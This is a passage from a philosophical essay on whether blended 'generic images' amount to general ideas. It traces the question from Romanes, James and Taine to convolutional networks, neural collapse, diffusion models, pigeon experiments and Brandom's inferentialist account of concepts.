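Romanes chose the word "recept" to suggest that the mind receives such ideas passively, whereas it has to conceive a concept by deliberately bringing things together. One of his examples is an eight-month-old infant who, according to the physiologist William Preyer, treated all glass bottles as belonging with his feeding bottle. Another concerns water-fowl, which land differently on water than on ground or ice. Romanes inferred that they have one recept for solid surfaces and another for fluid ones. A person has the same two recepts but can also name them, which raises them to concepts.

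Romanes thought that naming the blend lets the mind treat the idea itself as an object, know it as abstract, and build further ideas from it. He left open for the time being whether this made a difference of degree or of kind.

James Sully, a psychologist whom Romanes quotes, also described the blending of dog images as a passive process in which "the resemblance forces itself upon the mind", but he counted the result as a concept, of the more concrete sort. He thought active comparison was needed only when the resemblance is less striking. Romanes objected that calling the blend a concept settles the evolutionary question without proof. If an infant's blended image of a man and an adult's named idea of mankind are both concepts, they can differ only in how abstract they are.

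Sully's classification makes it easier to explain how a child gets from one kind of idea to the other. But it also hides a change that Romanes was right to mark, since a child who never confuses a man with a dog may still be unable to think anything about men as such. It is less certain that naming explains that change.

### Stages between the blend and the concept

The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, distinguishes three stages of naming. At the lowest, an animal or infant merely associates a sound with an impression, and a clever dog can do this with many words. Later the child associates words with relations it has noticed, such as "near" and "far". Only at the third stage does "ball" signify a general idea of which the ball on the floor is one example. The same word can occur at all of these stages, so attaching a word to a blend does not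 by itself produce a concept. If Romanes means a name that the speaker already understands as covering the class, naming presupposes the generality he wants it to explain.

Morgan's own account starts from relations. Someone sees two billiard balls a span apart, and then two pieces of chalk at the same distance. As other objects replace these, she notices that the distance stays the same, and can then think of it separately from the objects. Morgan insists that repetition alone would only make the relation feel familiar. To form a conception, she has to look back over the cases, analyse them to find what they share, and attend to that. He is inclined to think that she could not do this effectively without a name or another symbol to hold the result.

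His examples are hard to explain as blended pictures. A composite photograph could perhaps show two smudges a span apart. But people also conceive of similarity in general, which holds between two colours, two musical notes or two tastes, and no picture could blend those.

Morgan was also less willing than Romanes to credit animals with general ideas. Romanes thought the higher animals had a general idea of what is good to eat, because they examine unfamiliar food before accepting it. Morgan held that a puppy at the stage of mere sense-experience connects certain sights with certain tastes, and that separating objects from their edibility is "our affair, not the puppy's". An animal's behaviour may therefore fit a general idea that only the observer has. The same difficulty affects experiments in which animals sort pictures.

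Théodule Ribot thought the transition was gradual. In his *The Evolution of General Ideas* (1899), the generic image belongs to a lower stage of abstraction that needs no words. At the intermediate stage, words accompany the images and slowly replace them, and at the highest stage only words remain in consciousness. He likened the mind that forms a generic image to a crucible, in which the resemblances collect at the bottom while the differences evaporate.

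He also put the point in symbols. If an experience has the parts a, b and c, abstracting a weakens b and c to x but does not delete them, so the abstract idea is a + x. Abstraction can come in degrees because b and c can become weaker and weaker.

Ribot applied this to working elephants in India, which learn to pass objects up to their driver. They toss up a bundle of clothes but lift an iron bar gently, and they pick up a sharp knife by its handle. Morgan would not credit them with ideas of hardness or sharpness as *isolates*, qualities considered apart from any object, but he allowed that they could be *predominant* in what an elephant perceives. Ribot agreed, but added that predominance and isolation differ only in degree.

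How strongly a quality stands out does vary only by degree, but it doesn't follow that the use of a quality does too. An elephant for which sharpness predominates will handle this knife with care. Someone who can consider sharpness by itself can also ask whether an object she has never seen is sharp, or think that a knife has lost its sharpness. Ribot's symbols don't explain how weakening b and c would make these thoughts possible.

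### James's reply

James accepted most of what Huxley had written about images and agreed with him, against Berkeley, that images can be indefinite. He rejected Hume's claim that every image is exact in every detail, pointing out that Hume must have pictured his own books without seeing every letter. He added that people differ greatly in how sharp their images are, which may be one reason the dispute between Locke and Berkeley lasted so long.

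James criticised the step from a generic image to a general idea. A man may regret that his image of an absent friend is so dim, yet his thought is about that friend alone. He may also think about all mankind while picturing one man very sharply. The sharpness of an image therefore does not determine whether the thought is about one person or everyone.

One image can even serve both purposes. James compares "What a wonderful man Jones is!" with "What a wonderful thing Man is!" The speaker may hear the same word and have the same picture in mind each time, but he means to exclude Napoleon from the first remark and include him in the second. The difference must lie in something other than the picture.

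Adding more images would not produce a general idea. The philosopher James Mill had suggested that the word "man" calls up a great many ideas of individual men, which run together into one complex idea. William James replied that no collection of images amounts to the thought of all the possible members of a class. The class of men includes people the thinker has never met and people not yet born, of whom he has no images.

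He traced the mistake to an assumption that Locke's followers and critics shared, that an idea can be about something only by resembling it. On that assumption, a general idea has to look general, and a blurred picture comes closest to doing so. But a composite photograph is one particular photograph, with a definite brightness at every point. In the example above, the value at the cheek is 180, which is as exact as 200 or 80.

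James thought the French philosopher Hippolyte Taine had a truer view. Taine had seen twenty or thirty araucarias at Kew Gardens, and his memories of them had merged into one vague image. He denied that this image was his general idea of an araucaria, because it was a rough sketch of a single tree. The idea applied to the whole class and was so clear that he never failed to recognise an araucaria.

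The point about recognition is weaker than it looks, because a blurred image can still be used to give definite answers. Someone could compare new faces with the composite and accept any whose brightness at the cheek is within 30 of the composite's 180. This rule accepts the five sitters with a brightness of 200 and rejects the scarred man, although his portrait went into the blend. Because such a rule judges by closeness to the average, it can wrongly reject a hairless or three-legged dog. Still, reliable recognition alone would not show that Taine had anything more than an image and a rule for comparing things with it.

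James's cases don't have this weakness. If they are right, a blurred image is neither necessary nor sufficient for a general thought, which is enough to refute Huxley's identification of the two. Galton's own research adds to the difficulty. He asked people to picture their breakfast table and describe what they saw, and James reports that most of the scientists he first approached said they had no mental images at all, though they presumably had general ideas. Galton could reply that they had general impressions, which he regarded as faint editions of generic images, but then the picture is no longer what makes the idea general.

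None of this rules out generic images. Memories may well blend as Huxley described, and the blends may help people and animals recognise things. Romanes could accept all of James's cases, because he never claimed that a recept was already a concept. He and James disagree about what must be added to a recept to make it a concept. Taine, in sentences that Romanes quotes and James leaves out, said that the addition was the name "araucaria". James's example of Jones and Man counts against that answer too, since the word is the same in both remarks.

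### What the fringe supplies

James's own answer was the *fringe*, a faint sense of relations that surrounds an image or a word. It includes a feeling of where the thought is heading and of images that are about to come but are not yet in focus. A geometer can have the same triangle in mind whether he is thinking about triangles in general or about a chalk mark he wants to rub out, and the fringe distinguishes the two thoughts.

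A feeling is a particular event in one person's mind, just as an image is. If a blurred image is too particular to be general, adding a particular feeling should not help. James saw this difficulty and accepted that the feeling is particular. He held that even the thought of a whole class is a single passing event, and that the word "universality" applies only to its "use, import, or reference". On this view, the fringe makes the image general through its effect on what the person thinks next, without being general in itself.

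This brings James closer to Berkeley than he admitted. He mocked Berkeley for writing that an idea "stands for" others instead of saying that the mind knows something general. But for a thought to be about a thing, James's own account requires only that the thought lead to a later state of mind that either acts on the thing or resembles it. He also allowed that the old theory of a swarm of ideas becomes respectable if we replace each idea with a nerve process that is just beginning. Together these processes might produce the fringe.

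James adds that a person's meaning is present when she speaks, and that she can know it. A speaker who praises Jones is already excluding Napoleon, and can know this without waiting to see what she thinks next. This fits ordinary experience, but James calls the understood meaning a "mysterious plus", says that introspection cannot isolate the fringe, and does not claim to explain how it depends on the brain. The fringe is a persuasive description of what general thinking feels like, but it does little to explain how a thought comes to cover cases the thinker has never met.

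The part about effects is easier to test. If someone means all triangles, she should apply her conclusion to a triangle of a different shape and withdraw it when she finds one it doesn't fit. If she means only the figure on the page, another triangle should make no difference to her. Averaging, whether on a photographic plate or in a neural network, does not produce these effects unless something else uses the average to produce them.

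In his chapter on reasoning, James describes a further use of general ideas. To reason about vermilion, a person may consider it only as a compound of mercury and ignore its colour, weight and price. Whatever she knows about mercury compounds then applies to the vermilion in front of her. A blend of all the vermilion she had ever seen would be a vivid red and would show no mercury. James thought that an animal's recept could not be used this way. When Darwin called "where is it?" to his terrier, she searched the thicket and then looked up into the trees. Her idea of some animal to be hunted prompted action but had, in James's words, "no theoretic consequence".

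### James's polyp

James required surprisingly little for conception, which he defined as the function by which a mind picks something out and means the same thing again. He wrote that a polyp, a tiny water animal with no brain, would be a conceptual thinker if a feeling of "Hollo! thingumbob again!" ever passed through its mind. The thing picked out can be a class, but it can equally be a colour or one's own armchair.

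A polyp that contracts whenever something touches it may go through the same state each time without recognising anything. James argued that if a state merely recurs, the creature is not aware of having been in it before. To know a thing as the same, it needs a second state that differs from the first by including the thought "again". He also thought that conception is complete only if the thinker can tell what she means from what she does not mean.

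James treats generality separately from conception. Someone who singles out the white of this morning's snow has conceived a quality, but she has not yet thought of it as belonging to this snow alone or to all white things. When she does either, she forms a new conception. The polyp's "thingumbob again" is not enough for a general idea, because the polyp could meet James's condition by recognising one pebble, without any idea of pebbles in general.

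## Do image-recognition networks form generic images?

Training a network on thousands of photographs of dogs resembles Galton's procedure in that a single set of weights has to serve for all the photographs, as a single plate served for all the sitters. But in the convolutional networks that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, the early layers do not blend the photographs into one dog. Something like an average, though not a picture, appears only near the output, after long training.

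### Averaging an edge and detecting one

Consider two pictures that each consist of four pixels in a row, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright:

[0, 0, 1, 1] and [0, 1, 1, 1]

The images [0, 0, 1, 1] and [0, 1, 1, 1] are both dark on the left and bright on the right, but their edges are in different places. A composite photograph averages them pixel by pixel and gives [0, 0.5, 1, 1], in which the edge is a grey blur.

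A *convolutional network* begins by sliding small filters across the picture. A filter is a short list of weights, and *convolution* means applying the same weights at every position. The filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so it gives [0, 1, 0] for the first picture and [1, 0, 0] for the second. The 1 marks where dark turns to bright. The network then sets negative results to zero and applies *max-pooling*, which keeps the largest number in each neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood covers all three positions, the result is 1 for both pictures.

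The same two steps turn the composite into [0.5, 0.5, 0] and then into 0.5, a weaker response than either original gives. Averaging preserved some information about where the edges were but lost some of their contrast. Max-pooling keeps the contrast but discards the location of the edges and how many there are, so [0, 1, 0, 1] still gives 1 even though it goes from dark to bright twice.

In a real network, training sets the weights of many filters in each layer, and the pooling neighbourhoods are small. The next layer applies its own filters to the pooled results, so it can detect a corner where two edges meet without requiring either edge to be in an exact place. Later layers can detect shapes made of corners in the same way.

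### Buckner's transformational abstraction

In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that convolution and pooling supply the mechanism for abstraction that Locke and Hume lacked. Locke could not explain how a mind leaves out the differences between triangles, and Hume attributed the ability to pick suitable examples to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Buckner calls his alternative *transformational abstraction*.

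Researchers in computer vision use the term "nuisance variation" for differences in size, position or angle that do not affect what a thing is. Compared pixel by pixel, a cat seen from the front may resemble a dog seen from the front more than it resembles the same cat seen from behind. Each layer of the network transforms the picture so that such differences count for less. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience, in which the categories start out like sheets of paper crumpled together into a ball. The layers gradually unfold the sheets until a flat boundary can separate them.

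He therefore defines one format as more abstract than another, relative to a set of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that gets in the way of those tasks. In the four-pixel example, the pooled 1 is more abstract than [0, 1, 0] for detecting an edge, though it is useless for locating one. On this definition, abstraction is measurable and comes in degrees, but it is relative to a task that somebody has chosen.

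Buckner uses the theory to reconcile Locke with Berkeley and Hume. On his reading, the general idea of a triangle is a region of activation space to which the transformations map triangles of every shape. The region contains right-angled and equilateral triangles without being either, which makes clear sense of Locke's "all and none of these at once". Buckner agrees with Berkeley and Hume that people reason with particular examples, and suggests that a mind can produce these by running the transformations in reverse, from a point in the region back to a picture.

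The first half of this reconciliation removes Locke's contradiction but doesn't put a general idea inside the network. When the network processes an equilateral triangle, its activations are one definite vector, just as a composite is one definite photograph. The region exists only in the sense that the network would treat the other points in it similarly. This agrees with James's view that a thought's generality lies in its use, but leaves open how much a network uses the region beyond attaching a label.

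Buckner acknowledges a technical difficulty with the second half. Max-pooling destroys information, so nobody can tell from the pooled 1 which of the two rows produced it. Engineers deal with this by training extra layers to fill in plausible details, and Buckner points to a network that generated pictures of chairs from many angles, including designs halfway between two existing chairs. He also cites an experiment in which information about nuisance variables was easiest to recover from the deepest layers, where one might have expected it to be lost.

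This explains well how a system could produce examples of a category. But Berkeley's geometer also disregards the particular angles of the triangle he has drawn, and a network can generate a red chair without treating its redness as irrelevant. Buckner claims only to explain subjective representations of categories, and sets aside concepts in the stricter sense that requires objective standards of correctness. He also leaves open whether such a network could learn properties like number or logical validity without further components.

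### Does the account assume what it should explain?

The philosopher Edmund Husserl had already argued, at the start of the twentieth century, that theories of this kind are circular. Suppose someone sees a red triangle, a red square and a green triangle. The red triangle resembles the square in colour and the green triangle in shape. To form the idea of red, she has to group the red triangle with the square, so she has to pick out colour as the respect that matters. If she does this by noticing that the resemblance is like others she has met before, we then have to explain how she picked out those. Either the explanation never ends, or she had the idea of colour from the start.

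Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an inner language, later made a similar argument that similarity of content presupposes identity of content. The objection to convolutional networks is that pooling summarises similar features and the next layer summarises similar summaries. Adding layers would then yield only similarities among similarities, never a single content that a thinker could mean again, count or deny.

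The best reply is that a mechanism can group things by a property without first representing that property. The filter (−1, 1) responds to edges because of its weights and doesn't need an idea of an edge for comparison. Training can arrive at such weights simply because they reduce the loss. Given the same pictures, training will group the two triangles together if the labels are shapes, or the two red figures if the labels are colours, so the loss determines which resemblance counts. Buckner adds that designers build only very general assumptions into the architecture. One such assumption, which contains no idea of a triangle or a chair, is that the exact position of a feature seldom matters to what an object is.

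So there is no regress within the network. But the people who wrote the labels already had the concept of a triangle, and they sorted the pictures as Galton sorted his portraits. The reply shows how a learner can come to group things correctly with a teacher's help, but the empiricists wanted to show more than that.

However, networks do not depend wholly on labels for their groupings. López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes* (2020), points out that scene-recognition networks like the one with the airplane units also developed units for chairs and tables, which nobody had labelled. Such matches can be loose, as the low scores in Network Dissection indicate, and the scene labels still rewarded the network for detecting furniture, but the labellers did not supply the grouping "chair". An animal has no labels, but hunger and injury might similarly make some resemblances matter more than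 others.

The reply is less successful against the part of the objection about identity. Both rows of pixels produce exactly the same output, so a network can return to the same state. But a recurring state is not yet a thought that someone can deny or count with, as James's polyp illustrates. Filtering and pooling do not make those further uses possible.

### Neural collapse

A more literal kind of averaging appears late in training. People often continue to train a classifier after it labels every training picture correctly, because the loss can still fall as the network assigns more probability to the right labels. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) examined the last layer before the scores during this phase. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven collections of pictures and found the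 same pattern, which they named *neural collapse*.

If h is the activation vector for one picture, the *class mean* μ is the average of h over all the training pictures in a class. With μ measured from the average of all the classes, the pattern has four parts:

1. The vectors for pictures of the same class gather at their class mean, so the variation within the class shrinks towards zero.
2. The class means become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
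3. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's choice of label comes to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class whose mean is nearest to h.

For three classes the cosine is −1/2, so the means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, like the directions A, B and C in the earlier example of superposition. For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and for a thousand it is barely more than 90.

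The fourth part follows from the others. The squared distance between h and a class mean is

|h − μ|² = |h|² − 2 h·μ + |μ|²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if all the means are equally long. The nearest mean is then the one with the largest h·μ. Once the weights have lined up with the means, the network's scores rank the classes by this same quantity. For example, if the three means are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a new picture has h = (0.2, 0.6), its distances from the means are about 1.0, 0.75 and 1.6, and its dot products with them are about 0.2, 0.42 and −0.62. The second class has the smallest distance and the largest dot product, so both calculations select it.

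Papyan and colleagues thought the collapse brought benefits, including better performance on new pictures. Accuracy on new pictures rose during the extra training in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, but the median gain was only about a third of a percentage point. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, two of the three networks got worse.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguished collapse on training pictures from collapse on new ones, which earlier work had often conflated. They confirmed that training pictures usually collapse to their class means, but found that new pictures do not. They also argued that it would be unrealistic to expect every new picture to land on the correct point whatever the size of the training set, because a network trained on ten pictures would then have to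 classify all others about as well as possible. A network could also collapse perfectly on its training pictures and still give random answers to new ones. Collapse is therefore mainly a fact about how a network fits the pictures it was trained on.

The nearest-mean rule holds up better on new pictures. Papyan and colleagues found that the network's labels for them matched the rule more and more often as training went on. A new picture of a dog can therefore lie far from the dog mean and still be labeled "dog" because the other means are farther away. Networks vary in how closely they fit this pattern, since collapse is a matter of degree and, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out, begins before training error reaches zero.

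### Is a class mean a generic image?

The class mean has some of the properties that Huxley and Galton wanted. It is an average of many cases, and the network classifies new cases by how close they are to it, as someone might compare new faces with a composite. Researchers calculate the mean from outside the network, but the final weights line up with it, so the network itself contains something proportional to the average dog.

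Galton averaged the faces directly, so their differences survived as blur. A network transforms the pictures before the averaging, until those of one class are nearly alike. In a fully collapsed network, the last layer has none of the blur that Galton prized.

Likeness between classes also disappears. A composite of dogs looks more like a composite of cats than like a composite of trucks. All three are classes in CIFAR10, one of the datasets that Papyan and colleagues used, and after full collapse the dog mean would be exactly as far from the cat mean as from the truck mean. Equal distances suit a network whose only task is to tell the ten labels apart, but blends that kept the look of their originals could not be equally far apart. The loss of detail may also explain why Hui and colleagues found that more collapse sometimes made the last layer less useful for a different task.

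López-Rubio rejects averages altogether and holds that deep networks learn regions, not prototypes. He defines a unit's category as the set of inputs that activate it above some threshold. This conflicts with neural collapse less than it seems to, because the nearest-mean rule also divides activation space into regions, one around each mean. Both descriptions are therefore correct at the end of a collapsed network. López-Rubio's description is better for the middle layers, where his chair and table units are. Several units there respond to slightly different sets of chairs. A typical chair activates nearly all of them, and an odd one activates only a few, so the category has a fuzzy border without any average chair at its centre.

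### Which layers contain pictures?

Huxley's generic images were supposed to be picture-like. Balog (2009), in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content*, discusses Fodor's test for whether a representation is picture-like. Any part of a picture of a dog is a picture of some part of the dog, and there is no single correct way to divide the picture. The sentence "Judas is an apostle" does have a correct division, into subject and predicate, and an arbitrary run of letters from the middle of it stands for nothing. Balog points out that the test is hard to apply to the mind because it is unclear which parts of a brain event should count. The test is easier to apply to the early layers of a convolutional network, because their activations form a grid that corresponds to the picture.

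The pixels pass the test, and so, roughly, does the output of an early filter, which researchers call a *feature map*. The left half of an edge map depicts the edges in the left half of the photograph, and any smaller piece depicts the edges in a smaller patch. This works only if one divides the maps by position. Dividing them by filter gives, for instance, all the vertical edges in the whole photograph, which are an aspect of the scene and not a part of it.

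Pooled maps become less like images in deeper layers. They are still grids, but each position depends on a larger area of the photograph, and eventually may depend on most of it. Many networks finally reduce each map to a single number, so one entry in the resulting vector might indicate that there is fur somewhere in the photograph. The entries do not depict separate parts of a dog, as regions of a picture would. A class mean is an average of such vectors, so its entries do not depict parts of a dog either, and it is not a generic image in Huxley's full sense.

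A format can fail the test for pictures without having the structure of a thought. The pooled vector fails that test and, unlike a sentence, has no division into subject and predicate.

Fodor also suggested that picture-like processing can be recognised by timing it. Checking a list of people for red hair takes longer when the list is longer, because one has to go through the entries. A group photograph can be checked by laying a coloured filter over it, which takes the same time for five people as for twenty-five. Balog presents such results as evidence about format, though not conclusive evidence. Timing doesn't help with convolutional networks, because every layer takes the same time for one dog as for ten, including layers whose output fails the test of parts.

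### Transformers and training without class labels

Many newer vision models are transformers that process square patches of a picture the way a language model processes tokens. Attention gives each patch a weighted average of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on the picture. The model has no pooling step to make it tolerant of small shifts in position, so it has to learn most of that tolerance in training.

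This counts against treating max-pooling as essential to abstraction. Buckner had allowed that other operations might do the same job, and his definition of abstraction applies to any network that becomes more tolerant of nuisance variation. The averaging in attention also differs from Galton's, because it combines parts of one picture rather than pictures of many individuals. But it makes the test of parts harder to apply. The grid of patches can survive to the last layer, but after many rounds of mixing, the vector at the dog's ear may carry information about the whole scene, so its place in the grid no longer guarantees that it depicts the ear.

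Changes in training matter more for neural collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a 2026 review, describes neural collapse as occurring in classifiers, but many recent vision models do not learn from a fixed list of classes. Some learn to match pictures with captions. To label a picture, such a model compares its vector with those of several phrases and picks the closest. This resembles the nearest-mean rule, but the vector for "dog" comes from words instead of an average of dog pictures. Hui and colleagues also note that models trained on huge collections from the internet often complete less than one full pass through the data. Such models never fit their training examples closely enough to collapse on them. We can still calculate an average vector for dogs in any of these models, but nothing in the training ensures that the model uses it.

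### Image generators

Even a network that produces pictures may not store a blended image of each kind of object. López-Rubio describes experiments on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, in which researchers found units linked to kinds of objects. Activating one added a new object to the scene and adjusted its surroundings to match, so that a new window could produce reflections elsewhere in the room. Switching the unit off could remove the object and leave a plausible background. Trying to put a door in the middle of the sky often had no effect, whereas one could paste a stored picture of an average door anywhere.

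Many later generators are *diffusion models*, which compute something close to a composite. In a simple version, people add random noise to training pictures and train the model to predict the originals, using squared error as the loss. Suppose the only originals are the two rows of pixels from before, equally common, and the noise is so heavy that it is impossible to tell from the input which one it was. The second pixel is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so predicting g for it gives an average loss of (g² + (1 − g)²)/2, which is smallest at g = 0.5. The best prediction for the whole row is therefore [0, 0.5, 1, 1], the same blurred edge that Galton's method would give.

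To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by its current prediction, which at first is close to a blend of many pictures. As a shape emerges, fewer originals would fit it, so the prediction averages over fewer and more similar pictures and becomes sharper, until it shows one particular dog. In practice, many of these models work on compressed codes instead of pixels, so the early blend may not look like a composite photograph. If the prompt is "dog", the blend is an average of dogs only because people had captioned the training pictures.

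## Does sorting things correctly show that a system has a general idea of the class?

A network can label photographs of dogs that were not in its training data, whatever it stores about dogs. We would normally credit a person who did this with a general idea of dogs. In the 1960s, psychologists had to decide whether to credit pigeons with general ideas too.

### Pigeons that sorted photographs

Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported the experiment in *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon* (1964). They projected hundreds of colour photographs onto a screen in the pigeon's chamber. Pecking brought food only when the photograph showed one or more people. The photographs varied widely, but those with and without people were otherwise similar. The pigeons readily learned the difference and also responded correctly to new photographs.

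Memory for individual photographs cannot explain the last result, since the birds had never seen the new ones. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) noted that other laboratories had repeated the experiment. They also explained why natural pictures mattered. An animal in nature meets an open-ended series of acorns, but psychologists had used other materials to study discrimination because it was easier and cheaper, assuming that the process is the same whatever the animal discriminates.

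A general idea also covers an open class, so the pigeons passed a relevant test, but the experiment does not show what they were responding to. People in photographs share colours and outlines, and a bird that compared each picture with a blend of earlier ones could sort most new pictures correctly. According to *Avian Visual Cognition*, pigeons readily group things that look alike, and this likeness is one basis of their categories.

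Pigeons did much worse when the members of a class did not look alike. Experimenters showed them 80 pictures of a closed curve and a dot, to be sorted by whether the dot was inside the curve. After 49 sessions the birds had still not learned to do this. The experimenters then coloured the inside of each curve bright red and, once the birds could sort these pictures, darkened the red in steps until it matched the black background. Afterwards the pigeons could sort new curves and dots, but only to a limited extent. Two photographs of people usually share some simple visual features, but two pictures of a dot inside a curve can share none.

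### What a trained parrot lacks

The philosopher H. H. Price thought that recognising something already involves using a concept, and Peter Geach disagreed. Psychologists have tended to apply the word "concept" broadly. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) draws on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, who found that psychologists credit concepts to animals that respond systematically and suitably to different stimuli. Philosophers since Descartes have more often tied concepts to language.

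If reliable sorting were enough for having a concept, the pigeons would have a concept of a person. But Brandom (2018) points out in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* that iron would then have concepts too, because it sorts its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. Requiring that the response be learned would exclude iron, but Brandom thinks that learned sorting is not enough either.

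Brandom imagines a wand whose handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Someone who tries it out might find that cats and doorknobs are grivey and dogs and microphones are not. She can now apply the word correctly every time, but she doesn't know what she has learned about the cat. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are just as uninformative until the owner explains that red means throw away, green means keep, and yellow means decide later. The explanation turns the labels into descriptions because anyone who hears it knows what follows from each colour. He takes this idea from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that words describe things only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications".

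A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things can label them but has no concept of red, because it does not know that red things are coloured or that nothing red can be wholly green.

An image classifier is in much the same position. Its labels compete only because their probabilities have to add up to 1, so a higher probability for "dog" leaves less for "cat". This may make the classifier seem to do better. But if someone added the label "animal", it would compete with "dog" in the same way, although every dog is an animal.

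Brandom counts practical consequences as well as theoretical ones, since a red sticker can simply mean "throw this box away". This makes it harder to separate sorting things from having a concept of them than the parrot example suggests. A program might open a cat flap whenever a classifier's score for "cat" is high. The label then has a consequence, but so does the bending of the metal strip in a thermostat. Brandom presumably wants the system to infer the consequence, but an observer may not be able to tell an inference from a mere effect.

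Language models do far better on this test than image classifiers. Much of what people write is about what follows from what, and current models readily answer that a red ball is coloured and cannot be green all over. But a parrot could learn those two answers too. Brandom notes that a system that learns to respond to complicated combinations of features has only mastered compound labels. A convincing test would therefore give the model premises that are unlikely to appear together in its training data, such as a few stated implications of a made-up word, and ask what else must be true.

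Some philosophers think Sellars and Brandom ask for too much. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, objects to their view that having a concept requires language, because it leaves a gap between human reason and the abilities of infants and other animals, from which reason must have grown. He agrees that a concept is useful only in combination with others, but thinks animals can combine representations this way when they solve problems. Brandom accepts calling labels a kind of concept, provided people do not then treat them as descriptions. His disagreement with the psychologists is therefore partly about words, and Romanes thought the same of the dispute over animals' general ideas in his own day.

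### Noticing one's own mistakes

The philosopher Colin Allen looked for a test that goes beyond sorting but does not require language. In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), he and Marc Hauser, who studied animal behaviour, described experiments on how animals behave towards the dead, which they hoped would avoid the charge of anthropomorphism. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen proposed looking for evidence that an animal monitors its own errors in telling things apart. He argued that only an internal representation that we can reasonably call a concept could explain this ability.

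The proposal is attractive because a creature that notices it has mistaken a fox for a dog must distinguish being a dog from whatever triggered its first response. James's polyp, which enters the same state at every touch, does nothing that requires this distinction.

Pigeons in the photograph experiment also stopped making mistakes, but the food could have caused this without any bird noticing that it had been wrong. Training could likewise reduce a classifier's mistakes without the classifier noticing them. The loss is a number in the training program, and once training ends, a mistaken answer normally changes nothing in the network.

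Assigning a low probability to an answer is also different from noticing an error, because it happens before anyone has established that the answer is wrong. If a program passed a picture to a human whenever the network's highest probability was below 70 per cent, it would catch some mistakes, but it would also flag many correct answers and miss every mistake made with a probability of 70 per cent or more.

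Still, Allen's claim that only a concept could explain error-detection is too strong. Suppose one classifier examines a small version of each picture, a second examines an enlarged version, and a program withdraws the first answer whenever the second contradicts it. This system would detect and correct many of its own errors, yet each part might only apply labels. Noticing errors is evidence that a system has a concept only if the correction draws on something other than more sorting, such as the knowledge that dogs do not climb trees.

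### A parrot that answered questions

Brandom's parrot is imaginary, but the psychologist Irene Pepperberg worked with a real one called Alex. She asked him in which respect, such as colour or shape, two objects were the same or different. Boge reports that Alex succeeded even with objects he had not met before and with colours new to the test. A label for each colour would not be enough, because the right answer for two red objects of different shapes is "colour" when the question is what is the same and "shape" when it is what is different.

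The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used Alex to set out conditions for having a concept that require more than reliable sorting but less than mastery of a language. As Boge describes their account, a creature with a concept can identify objects and properties and identify them again later. Its representations do not depend on the present stimulus, and they are more abstract than grouping things by a visible mark, such as birds by their beaks. Each concept also belongs to a *minimal semantic net*. To have the concept of red, a creature needs a contrasting colour, such as green, and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square. It can then combine either colour with either shape, but it does not combine red with green or round with square.

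A classifier with the labels dog, cat and cow contrasts things only by type of animal. Engineers can easily add a second set of outputs for colour, which would give the network something like the required grid of combinations. But its activations would still depend entirely on the current picture, so it would not meet the condition of independence from the stimulus. A language model can produce text about red things when no red thing is present. It is unclear whether this makes its representations independent of the stimulus, because the word "red" in its input is also a stimulus.

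Newen and Bartels consider their conditions met if crediting a creature with these abilities is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour. Success on a test is therefore weak evidence of them if a simpler explanation would also predict it.

### Correct answers from the wrong cue

Some well-known explanations of this simpler kind come from image recognition. Researchers found that one successful classifier of horse pictures relied on a caption that appeared on many of the horse photographs. Others found that convolutional networks of the 2010s often classified pictures by texture, where people go by shape, so a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant could be labelled "elephant". Tests on ordinary pictures had not revealed either problem, because those pictures had the usual captions and textures.

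Researchers call this the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' unintentional signals. Boge concludes that networks have *functional concept proxies* instead of concepts. These structures give a network abilities similar to or better than those that concepts give people, but in some circumstances they fail in ways that show they are only proxies.

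People who have the concept of a dog also make mistakes, so the kind of mistake matters. Someone who takes a fox for a dog at dusk may well have the concept, but it is hard to say that someone who calls any picture with a certain caption a horse has the concept of a horse. Boge has another reason for caution, which does not depend on mistakes. He sees little evidence that present networks are conscious, and he thinks conscious experience is sometimes partly responsible for abilities we attribute to having a concept, as when someone imagines a triangle and sees what must be true of it.

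He also worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by using an unexpected cue that is a real and useful feature, though no human yet has a concept for it. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicted protein shapes to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases in a 2020 contest.

The following table sets out how four possible sorters should do on tests of increasing difficulty, if the class is dogs.

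| Test | Memory of each picture | A single cue | A blend and a comparison rule | A general idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from training | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| New but ordinary pictures | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pictures that lack the usual cue | Fail | Fail | Usually pass | Pass |
| Hairless dogs, and foxes | Fail | Unreliable | Often fail | Usually pass |
| Questions about what follows from being a dog | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

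The second test made the pigeons famous, but it rules out only the first kind of sorter. Most accuracy scores for image classifiers come from the same test.

### Rules from a few examples

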